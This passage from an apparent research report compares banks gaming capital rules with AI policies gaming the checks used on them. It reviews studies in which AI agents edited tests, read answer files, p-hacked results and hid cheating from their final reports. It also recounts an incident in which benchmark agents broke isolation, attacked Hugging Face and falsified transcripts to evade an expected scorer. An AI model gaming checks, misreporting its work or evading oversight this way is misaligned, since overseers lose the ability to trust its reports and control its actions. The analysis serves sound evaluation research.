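The most useful evidence would come from a second set of models that the Federal Reserve keeps private. Each year, it could apply the published and private models to the same holdings and scenario. Projected losses should fall under both sets if banks become safer, but only under the published ones if banks merely learn to exploit them. The private models must not affect capital requirements, or banks would have reason to work them out too.

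Loan data could show more directly whether banks seek out underestimated risks. Researchers could compare loans for which the published models project the same loss and check whether banks increasingly choose those with higher interest rates. They could also use banks' own stress tests, which the largest firms must still run. If banks bought more of the assets on which their own projections were worse than the Federal Reserve's, that would support Barr's first warning. If banks' projections instead moved closer to the Federal Reserve's every year, that would support his warning about a model monoculture, unless the official models had also become more accurate.

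Moving the stress test's balance-sheet date from December to September would provide a separate test of window dressing. If banks adjust their holdings for the stress test, they should do so in September instead of December and reverse the changes soon afterwards. Other year-end rules would still affect their behaviour in December, so a new adjustment in September would be clearer evidence than any change in December.

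The comment process will also leave a public record. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, and other business groups have already submitted a joint letter on the proposal. Researchers could count how many of the requested changes would raise projected losses and how many would lower them, and record which ones the Federal Reserve adopts. Bowman's argument would be stronger if the changes made the models better at predicting losses they had not been fitted to, even if most of the changes reduced capital requirements.

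The 2026 results are only a rough baseline for these comparisons. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the banks' combined capital fell less than in any test since the 2020 reform. But Barr considered the scenario mild by past standards, and the Federal Reserve mostly used its 2025 models, with a few changes. A fair comparison would need to apply the same scenario and models to banks' holdings before and after publication. Even then, only a severe recession would show whether either set of models projected the right losses.

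## When does a check still work on something optimised to pass it?

A check still works if its results have not influenced the thing it examines, or if the disadvantages of gaming it outweigh the benefits. Bank regulators can rarely meet the first condition, because a capital rule works only if banks respond to it. Developers of trained AI policies often can, at least for some of their diagnostics. The evidence from banks therefore applies much more to some checks on AI systems than to others.

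### Four ways a measure fails

Goodhart's law began as a 1975 remark about British monetary policy. It doesn't explain why a regularity breaks down when people use it for control, and different causes need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes.

A regressional failure occurs when picking the highest scores selects for chance errors as well as real quality. For example, when researchers sorted German loans by reported probability of default (PD), the group with the lowest PDs included many estimates that were too low by chance.

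An extremal failure occurs when a measure works in ordinary conditions but fails in unusual ones. Goldman Sachs's models assumed a normal distribution, and in August 2007 the bank had several losses in a row that those models placed 25 standard deviations from the average. Under the models, such a loss should happen once in 10^135 years (Colliard, 2015, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*).

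In a causal failure, the regulator's action changes the relation between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind-speed data to site windmills and builds so many that they slow the wind. Colliard's theoretical model of bank regulation shows a similar effect. A leverage ratio forces the safest banks to lend less, which raises the interest rate on loans. Riskier banks, which the ratio does not constrain, then gain more from each extra loan and have more reason to choose an optimistic risk model.

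An adversarial failure needs someone whose goals differ from the regulator's, such as a bank that cuts its repo for the last days of a quarter. Sometimes the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The internal ratings-based approach (IRB) created such a reward, because a low probability of default (PD) didn't reduce a bank's capital requirement until the rule began to use PDs.

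The other three kinds of failure can happen without bad intent, so they can affect a learned policy whether or not it makes sense to say it has goals. All four get worse as optimisation becomes stronger, which is why Manheim and Garrabrant consider them especially important for AI.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a developer trains 100 policies whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1. A test gives each policy a score equal to its quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The developer keeps the policy with the highest score.

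If a score is the sum of quality and error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations, or 3.55 units, above the mean. Quality and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of that on average.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best candidate |
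|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The policy with the highest score is better than average, and choosing from more candidates makes it better still. But its score exaggerates its quality by a factor of two, even though nobody cheated and the test was right on average before selection. A developer can therefore use the test to choose a policy but should not report the winning score as a measure of its quality. Similarly, the German IRB models ranked borrowers well but understated the level of risk.

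A second test corrects the exaggeration if its errors are independent of the first test's. The winner of 100 would then score 1.77 on average, which is its true quality. If the two tests' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would score 2.66. If their errors are identical, it would score 3.55 again, so repeating the same test gives no protection, however many times the developer does it.

### When harder selection stops helping

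The gain in quality depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as in a normal distribution. The next table gives the average quality of all candidates that score above a threshold when the errors come from a fatter-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation (Student's t with four degrees of freedom).

| Score above | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, fat-tailed errors |
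|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

If errors are normally distributed, a candidate that scores 10 most likely has about 5 units of quality and 5 of error, because 10 units of either alone would be far rarer. If errors are fat-tailed, a huge error is much more common than exceptional quality, so almost every candidate that scores above 10 is an ordinary one with a huge error. A developer who raises the threshold from 3 to 10 therefore gets a worse policy, even though it scores higher.

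*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves both results in general form. If errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the selected candidates' average quality rises without limit.

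They also examine a common safeguard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well with a second model of what people prefer. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. This penalty may not help when the scoring errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original except that one answer in 10,000 receives a mistaken score of a million. Its average score rises by about 100, but its average quality hardly changes. The penalty is small because answers with huge scoring errors were not especially rare to begin with, and the trained model only makes them slightly more common.

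This proves that such policies exist, but training will not necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under the usual penalty, and the scores of two preference models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. A developer can also rule out the problem by capping the score. However, Kwa and colleagues say the assumption that errors are independent of quality seems to be false in practice. Without it, selection can give a worse result than no selection at all, for example if a policy can raise its score only by neglecting something useful.

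### Tasks that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this kind of neglect in employment contracts. It considers a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker put more effort into them and less into the rest. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

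The theory supports the critics under some conditions. The incentive for a measured task should be weaker when the tasks competing with it are harder to measure, and sometimes a fixed wage is best even when some tasks can be measured well. European banks behaved much as the theory predicts when they prepared their capital ratios for a stress test and let their liquidity fall.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two alternatives to a weaker incentive. An employer can restrict what workers may do instead of rewarding results, which explains why employees with hard-to-measure jobs often face more rules. It can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong incentive for the first kind does not draw effort away from the second.

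### Giving manipulable data less weight

A regulator who knows that banks game a measure could keep using it but let less depend on it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model, each person has a true characteristic that a decision-maker wants to know and a separate ability to game. The observed figure is

```
observed figure = true characteristic + weight × gaming ability
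```

where the weight is how strongly the decision depends on the figure. (The full model has a further constant for how easy the figure is to manipulate, which is 1 here.) When the weight is zero, nobody games and the figure is accurate, but the decision-maker ignores it.

Suppose the true characteristic and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The decision-maker's estimate is the weight times the observed figure, plus a constant that corrects the average.

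| Decision rule | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the figure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trust it as if nobody gamed | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Trusting the figure completely is as bad as ignoring it. Repeatedly re-estimating the rule from new data helps a great deal but settles on a weight that is still too high. The best rule uses a weight of 0.59, and the decision-maker has to commit to it. People game less at that weight, so the new data would justify raising it to 0.74, but then people would game more and the data would get worse again.

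The same reasoning supports limits on how far a bank's own estimates can lower its capital requirement. Colliard likewise finds that, if the regulator cannot impose penalties, the requirement should respond less to the bank's report than it would if every report were honest. But the best version of this rule makes the requirement less sensitive across the whole range of reports, which a separate leverage ratio does not generally do.

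In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data, publishes it and then applies it to people who can alter their data at a cost. If the formula gives a figure a weight of 2, and raising that figure by *a* costs a person 2*a*², the person does best to raise it by 0.5. This costs them 0.5 and raises the prediction by 1. Doubling the weight would quadruple this bias, and doubling the cost of gaming would halve it.

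Spreading the weight over several figures also reduces the bias. If the statistician can use four separate figures with a weight of 0.5 each, and each is just as hard to alter, the total bias falls from 1 to 0.25. Some common machine-learning methods keep weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns, which also reduces gaming.

If the statistician knows how much effort gaming takes, a simple correction removes the bias. In this example, subtracting 1 from every prediction makes them accurate again. People still waste effort on gaming, because anyone who stopped would look 1 unit worse than they are. The correction works because everyone games by the same amount. In the studies of risk weights, weakly capitalised banks usually underreported more than others, so a uniform correction would penalise banks that report honestly and only partly correct the worst underreporting. Frankel and Kartik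 analyse this situation.

### Whom to audit and how much to punish

A supervisor can also audit banks to check whether their reports are true. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) concludes that supervisors should focus audits on banks that report low risk. These banks hold the least capital, so a bank gains most from a false report that makes it look safe. A bank that reports high risk already holds more capital and needs fewer audits.

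The selection example leads to the same advice without assuming dishonesty. The candidate with the best score tends to have one of the most favourable errors, so the developer should check that candidate most carefully.

Whether audits deter gaming depends on a simple comparison:

```
gain from gaming  <  cost of gaming + chance of detection × penalty
```

If a bank can save 4 million euros by underreporting, spends 0.5 million justifying its model and has a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 17.5 million to deter it. If the law allows a penalty of only 10 million, the chance of detection must exceed 35 percent. The value-at-risk backtest often failed to deter moderate underreporting by this measure, because its penalty was small and uncertain.

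A regulator can also use later losses to check whether a report was honest. In Colliard's model, a bank pays a penalty when its losses are unlikely according to the risk model it reported. Suppose a safe bank has a 90 percent chance of a good year and a risky one has a 50 percent chance. A bank that claims to be safe keeps 10 million euros after a good year and nothing after a bad one, while a bank that admits to being risky keeps 7 million either way. A risky bank would keep only 5 million on average by claiming to be safe, so it tells the truth. A safe bank also does best by telling the truth, because it keeps 9 million on average.

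The scheme weakens when the two kinds of bank are hard to tell apart. If a risky bank has an 80 percent chance of a good year, it expects 8 million from a false report and 7 million from a true one. It would then report honestly only if preparing the false report cost at least 1 million.

Penalising a bank after its risk model proves too optimistic can fail altogether for rare disasters. Two models may give the same estimates for every ordinary year and differ only for a severe crisis. By the time a crisis shows which model was too optimistic, the bank that used it may have failed and have no money left to pay the penalty. Colliard considers three solutions, all costly. The regulator could require enough capital for a bank to survive until the evidence arrives, pay banks for reporting cautiously, or promise to rescue only the failing banks that had reported high risk.

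Colliard (2019), the later journal version of the theory, focuses on audits. In the model, the supervisor does best by making capital requirements less sensitive to risk, because this reduces both the gain from a biased model and the need for audits. A national supervisor may also tolerate biased models if international rules require more capital than it thinks best.

The right penalty also depends on the bank. In Sizova's theory, risk-averse banks need smaller penalties than others. Banks that had underreported more in the past were less likely to switch to a stricter model, so actual penalties seem to have been too weak for the banks that most needed them.

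### When more monitoring produces less information

Closer monitoring can also discourage a bank from finding out how risky its investments are. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, give an example of a bank with a project that costs $1. The project's value to society depends on which of four equally likely conditions holds. The bank's owners value it differently, because the bank's creditors would bear some of the loss from a failure.

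| Condition | Value to society | Value to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | $0.22 |
| 3 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
| 4 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The bank can build a precise model that identifies the condition, or a rough one that only shows whether condition 1 holds. If the regulator sees every model, the bank builds only the rough one, because a precise one would lead the regulator to approve the project only in condition 4. The regulator approves the project whenever the rough model rules out condition 1, because the project's average value across the other three conditions is positive, and the bank invests in all three.

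If the regulator does not look for other models, the bank shows it the rough one and privately uses the precise one to avoid condition 3. The project's average value to society is then 10 cents instead of 5. Monitoring every model would be best if the bank built the precise one even when monitored, which it does in the example when it has less debt. The regulator therefore has to consider what information the bank will produce under each policy, as well as how much of it an inspection would reveal.

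### How a check can shape a policy

All of this theory, except the selection example, assumes that someone responds to the check. A learned policy may have no equivalent of a bank's owners, but a check can still influence it in four ways.

| Route | How the check affects the policy | Example from banking |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the policy to score well on the check | A capital formula rewards low PDs |
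| Choice among models | The developer keeps the candidate with the best result | A bank chooses the permitted method that gives a lower value-at-risk |
| Repeated fixing | The developer changes the policy until it passes | A bank changes its lending after each poor stress test |
| Recognition | The policy behaves differently when a situation looks like the check | A bank shrinks its balance sheet on the reporting date |

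Training puts the most pressure on a check because each improvement builds on the last. In the earlier example, if a developer tests 1,000 candidates at once and keeps the best, the winner's score includes 2.29 units of favourable error. If the developer instead runs ten rounds of 100, starting each round from the previous winner and adding new variation of the same size, the final score includes about 17.7 units of error. True quality also rises by 17.7 units in this simplified case. But if the errors have fat tails, or if raising the score takes effort away from something useful, many small steps can move a policy much further in the wrong direction than a single choice.

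Repeated fixing is easy to overlook as a way of optimising against a check, because each attempt looks like responsible maintenance. Suppose a faulty policy has a 5 percent chance of passing a check by luck. If the developer makes 20 ineffective changes and retests after each, the chance of at least one pass is 64 percent, assuming independent results. The policy would still have only a 5 percent chance of passing a new check with the same error rate and independent errors.

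Recognition here means only that a policy's behaviour depends on signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use. The test must contain such signs, and training must have made the policy respond to them, but the developer need not have trained the policy on that particular test. If earlier training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests, the policy may also behave better in a new test of the same kind than in ordinary use, even the first time anyone runs that test.

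If none of these routes connects a diagnostic to the policy, the policy has not been optimised to pass it. The diagnostic can still be inaccurate, but there is no reason to expect its errors to systematically favour the policy. Similarly, banks in most countries had little reason to game the leverage ratio before the financial crisis, because few regulators had set a minimum.

A diagnostic kept out of training can still mislead if it shares errors with something used in training. If a developer trains a policy on one group's ratings and tests it on another's, and both groups tend to mistake confident answers for correct ones, training will exploit a weakness that the test shares. In the selection example, shared errors are why the second test gave the winner 2.66 instead of 1.77, even though nobody had used that test to choose the winner.

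The resources needed to game a check, the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty therefore matter only if someone or something adjusts to them. Independence protects a check even when nobody is trying to game it.

### What developers can do that bank supervisors cannot

A developer can collect far more evidence about a policy than a supervisor can about a bank. Among very safe borrowers, there are usually too few defaults in a year to reveal even that a bank's estimated probability of default is half the true figure. A developer who suspects that a policy fails in 0.1 percent of cases instead of 0.05 percent can run it 100,000 times. If the suspicion is right, about 100 runs should fail instead of 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

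More runs help only if the test cases resemble real use. If the policy detects the test, all 100,000 runs have the same flaw, and the large sample gives a precise estimate only of behaviour under test, which may differ from behaviour in real use. Averaging across banks likewise cannot reveal an error that every bank shares.

A developer can find out whether a check has shaped the policy by training one copy with the check and another without it, then testing both by a method that neither training run used. If the copy trained with the check does better on the check but no better on the independent test, the improvement is gaming. Researchers studying banks in Germany could make a similar comparison only because supervisors approved portfolios in stages.

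A developer can also create the rare situation that worries it most, such as a chance for the policy to steal money without being caught, and repeat the test without causing real losses. A bank supervisor usually has to wait for a crisis. But such tests often have to be artificial, and the more artificial a test is, the more easily the policy may distinguish it from the real situation.

Developers can also examine a policy's internal calculations, which researchers could not do with the German banks' models. But they may not understand what they find. Supervisors already struggled with banks whose models had thousands of parameters, and a large language model can have hundreds of billions.

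An AI developer's greatest advantage over a bank regulator is that it controls the training. A regulator has to publish the capital formula and apply it to every bank, so each bank always has a reason to adapt to it. A developer can decide that a diagnostic will never influence training, model choice or repairs, though it may find that decision hard to keep to when the diagnostic reveals a fault it wants to fix.

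### Why penalties work differently on a policy

A bank can lose money, its licence or its permission to use a model, and its managers can lose their jobs. These threats work because people anticipate them. A trained policy owns nothing that a court could take, and only the people and companies responsible for it can be fined or sued.

A developer can punish a policy only by changing it, so penalising misconduct that a diagnostic detects makes the diagnostic part of the training. That training may remove the misconduct or only the part the diagnostic can detect, and the diagnostic will give the same good result either way. The comparison between the gain from gaming and the expected penalty therefore does not carry over directly from banks to policies. A larger penalty makes honest reporting more attractive to a bank, but in training a policy it also increases the pressure to evade the diagnostic.

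Training may also optimise a policy much more strongly than bank employees can optimise a risk model. Employees can try only a limited number of models, and they have to explain their choices to colleagues and supervisors. Many would refuse to enter a false figure, and evidence from existing German borrowers suggests that false inputs were uncommon. An automated training process can make a huge number of small changes without anyone having to justify each one, and only the score or the training data can keep it from producing dishonest behaviour.

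A bank always has an interest in holding less capital, even when nobody is checking. An AI policy has no tendency to game a diagnostic unless its training has produced one. The banks' record therefore overstates the risk of gaming for diagnostics that developers keep out of training, and may understate it for those they train on heavily.

The theory of audits applies most directly to the companies that build AI systems, because they can anticipate a fine, choose which tests to run and decide which results to show a regulator, just as a bank chooses which risk model to submit. If a good report brings lighter rules, Prescott's argument would support close inspection of the companies that report the safest systems. Selective reporting could make their results misleading even if every test were run honestly. If a company runs five equally accurate tests with independent, normally distributed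 errors and reports only the most favourable result, it will on average overstate its system's quality by about 1.2 standard deviations of the error.

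## What does the bank record predict for checks on trained policies, and has it happened?

The bank record suggests six predictions about checks on trained policies. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports two of them well: AI agents cheat more when a task is harder to complete honestly, and their reasoning often reveals cheating that their reports leave out. The evidence for the other four is partial or mixed.

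| Prediction | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|
| Errors gather where a small change in score pays most | Consistent, but with little direct testing |
| Rankings hold up better than absolute levels | Levels are too high, as predicted, but rankings can fail as well |
| Bias grows as failure nears | Good support |
| Failures enter through new cases | Suggestive |
| Behaviour changes when a policy recognises a test | Mixed |
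| Signals that nobody scores stay informative | Good support, though they miss some cheating |

Most of this evidence comes from studies of reward hacking, the AI term for gaming by a trained policy. Researchers typically give a finished model a task with an automatic check and count how often it cheats ("cheats" here implies nothing about intent). These experiments show how a policy responds to a check on its current task, but they are weaker evidence about how a developer's own diagnostics lose accuracy during training.

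Cheating rates differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan measured them for 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one case, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Anthropic's two best models scored 4.1 percent and Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

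A policy's tendency to cheat depends on its training, so the six predictions cover only where and when it will cheat if it does.

### Errors where the score pays most

German banks understated risk by the largest proportion on their safest loans, where a small cut in the risk estimate reduced required capital the most. Similarly, a trained policy will probably make most of the errors that raise its score where a small change affects the score most.

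In data analysis, the significance threshold is such a point. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. Moving from 0.06 to 0.04 therefore makes a result significant while hardly changing the evidence.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four AI coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A test chosen in advance would be significant about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98 percent. An analyst who reported only the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54 percent and about 76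 to reach 98 percent, so an agent can produce such rates without falsifying anything. Asking for a compelling finding encourages searching, so the rates would probably be lower under neutral instructions.

The researchers also measured how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. They reset the agent, reran it on random parts of the data, and checked whether it chose the same analysis more often when that analysis gave a low p-value. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it explicitly tried to limit its search. Multiplying a p-value by this kind of ratio corrects it. With a multiplier of 2.42, a reported 0.03 becomes 0.073, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction returned the rate of false findings to about 5 percent.

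An agent can favour a hypothesis without relaxing its significance threshold. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares two agents under a neutral prompt and a prompt that favoured confirming the hypothesis, with 20 runs of each. One agent often left out a rule for reaching a verdict. Among its runs without a rule, at least 10 of 12 supported the hypothesis under the confirming prompt, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt. The other agent never relaxed its threshold. But under the confirming prompt, five of its plans counted either of two results as support, up from one under the neutral prompt, which gave the hypothesis an extra chance to pass.

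Programming tasks give a rougher test. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) covers eight models and twenty tasks, with three runs of each combination. More models tended to cheat on the tasks where scores varied most, and the two tasks where no model cheated were among those with the least variation. On a pass-or-fail task, scores vary most when a model passes half the time, so a little extra help often changes the result on high-variation tasks.

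These results are all consistent with the prediction, but none of the studies changed where the score gives the most reward to see whether the errors would move with it.

### Scores are too high, and rankings can fail too

The German banks' models ranked borrowers well even though they set default probabilities too low. If AI tests work the same way, a policy's score should be too high for its actual ability, but the better of two policies should still score higher.

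The first half of this prediction clearly holds. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so the average score was 59 percent too high. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test's own files.

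The second half is doubtful, because the exaggeration was very uneven. One model did not cheat at all, while cheating multiplied some models' scores by up to five. Suppose one model passes 50 percent of the exercises but honestly solves only 10 percent, and another passes 40 percent and honestly solves 35 percent. The much weaker model then ranks first. In Germany, the understatement was more widely shared, so it changed the ranking less.

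A better policy and a worse one can also get the same score. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a small simulated robot earned a proxy reward for appearing to clean up dirt. One version learned to cover dirt instead of delivering it for disposal, and it earned a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0 out of a possible 4. A second version, trained with an added constraint, earned the same proxy reward but a true reward of 2.

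Even a ranking of models by how often they cheat may not carry over to another test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in text games planted with four kinds of opportunity to cheat. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of exploiting bugs in a game's code (8 percent) but the highest rate of tampering with its opponent's instructions (31.4 percent).

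### The over-optimisation curve

A proxy can rank policies correctly at first and then in reverse as optimisation continues. In the classic evidence for this, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate its preferences. They then optimised a language model against these smaller proxy models. The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

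They optimised in two ways. In the simpler one, called best-of-N, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true gain roughly followed this formula:

```
true gain = d × (a − b × d)
```

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The values of a and b depend on the proxy. For example, suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25.

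| Answers to choose from | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The best of 22,000 answers is then no better than the best of 6, although its proxy score is much higher. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, whose formula has the logarithm of d inside the brackets. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the height of the peak.

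*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation against the proxy increases, so a developer using one of them has at most one turning point to find.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the data behind the proxy. In their simplified model, it cannot exceed this limit:

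```
true gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )
```

K is the permitted amount of optimisation, measured as d². M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread in their true quality. If p is 1 percent, the gain is at most 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit also stops rising once K reaches 8.7, and further optimisation only adds risk.

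In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge and much smaller proxies, the peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, as the theory predicts. But a developer who watches only the proxy score cannot tell when the gain has peaked, because the proxy score keeps rising afterward.

### More cheating as honest success gets harder

Banks with little capital usually reported the least reliable risk figures, and some reported lower risk as they approached failure. If trained policies behave similarly, they will cheat more as they become less likely to pass a check honestly.

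Roth and colleagues tested this directly by making three games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in a word game. They ran each of five models ten times at every level. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Part of the increase could be because an agent that wins quickly has less time to come across the planted files. In a separate test with ten games in a row, models often took several games to find the cheat, then almost always used it again.

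Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the extreme case of difficulty by giving agents 20 programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said they would accept the work when all tests passed. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests or wrote special code for the contradictory one. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated.

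Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the specification priority over a contradictory test. After that, no model cheated in any of the 280 runs, which covered these five models and two others. Much of the earlier cheating may have come from conflicting instructions rather than a settled tendency to cheat. The study also had no solvable tasks for comparison, so the steady rise that Roth and colleagues found is better evidence for the prediction.

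Merely telling a model that it was under pressure had little effect. Ozer and Nti told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or faced shutdown, but the effect was not statistically reliable after correction for testing several hypotheses. In the text games, Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the prompt raised the stakes. Cheating seems to depend on whether honest work can succeed, much as a bank's gain from a low estimate depends on how short of capital it actually is.

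### New tasks and new routes

Underreporting in Germany came mainly from new loans, while estimates for existing borrowers hardly changed. A policy may similarly look sound on the cases its developer has already checked and fail on new ones.

The best related evidence is about cheating that spreads from one task to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Some agents saw a shared record in which a teammate's cheat had succeeded, and others saw an empty record. All then received a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the cheat succeed, 70 percent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others.

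Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection. Even when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected it, 34 percent of the agents that saw it still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer who fixes and retests only the task where the cheating began would therefore miss much of the cheating.

Cheating can also shift from one method to another. When Kouremetis told models not to search the internet for solutions, they searched less but probed the test's infrastructure more. Counting internet searches alone would have overstated the improvement.

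These results are only suggestive, because the German finding compares old and new cases under the same model. An equivalent AI study would follow one policy through a change in training and compare its errors on familiar and unfamiliar cases. The evidence gathered for this report includes no such study from 2025 or 2026.

### When agents know or guess how they will be checked

European banks improved their balance sheets just before stress tests and reversed many of the changes afterwards. A trained AI policy that detects a test could likewise behave better during it than in ordinary use.

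Experiments with announced checks give mixed results. Ozer and Nti told half of their agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file, and found no reliable reduction in cheating. Kouremetis found a much larger effect with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four sometimes cheated more when given a prompt against it.

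Telling a model what counts as cheating may therefore matter more than telling it that someone is watching. However, an announced check only approximates a test that the model recognises without being told. Neither experiment compared a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in ordinary use.

In July 2026, AI agents seem to have tried to work out how a check operated. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that the agents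 seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Within hours, the agents could generate the correct flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many therefore looked for ways to alter the transcripts or the programs they were supposed to attack. METR found small successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had not put the expected check in place, so expecting a check was enough to shift the agents' effort from cheating to concealment.

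This is close to what banks do when they study a regulator's model, but it is not evidence of window dressing, because the agents knew they were in a benchmark and behaved badly anyway. The incident supports a narrower version of the prediction, that a policy adapts its behaviour to what it expects the check to measure.

### What the reasoning reveals and the report omits

The interest rates that German banks charged did not affect their capital requirements, and the rates seem to have reflected risks that the banks' reported estimates left out. For AI systems, the equivalent would be a signal that played no part in training, selecting or repairing the model.

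One candidate is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the runs of the three models that cheated on Ozer and Nti's impossible tasks, the reasoning identified the contradiction 95 percent of the time, but the final report clearly disclosed it only 27 percent of the time. Earlier, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

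Asking models what they would do was far less useful. Ozer and Nti gave seven models workplace dilemmas, and when the models answered as themselves, they chose a shortcut in 1 of 700 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose one, but it cheated in 86 percent of the programming runs. The answers may have revealed so little because developers train models heavily on how they answer questions.

But reading models' reasoning did not catch every case of cheating when Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models on hacking tasks in 2026. All five cheated, at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) in *最新安全评估报告*. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most models did not admit to cheating when asked.

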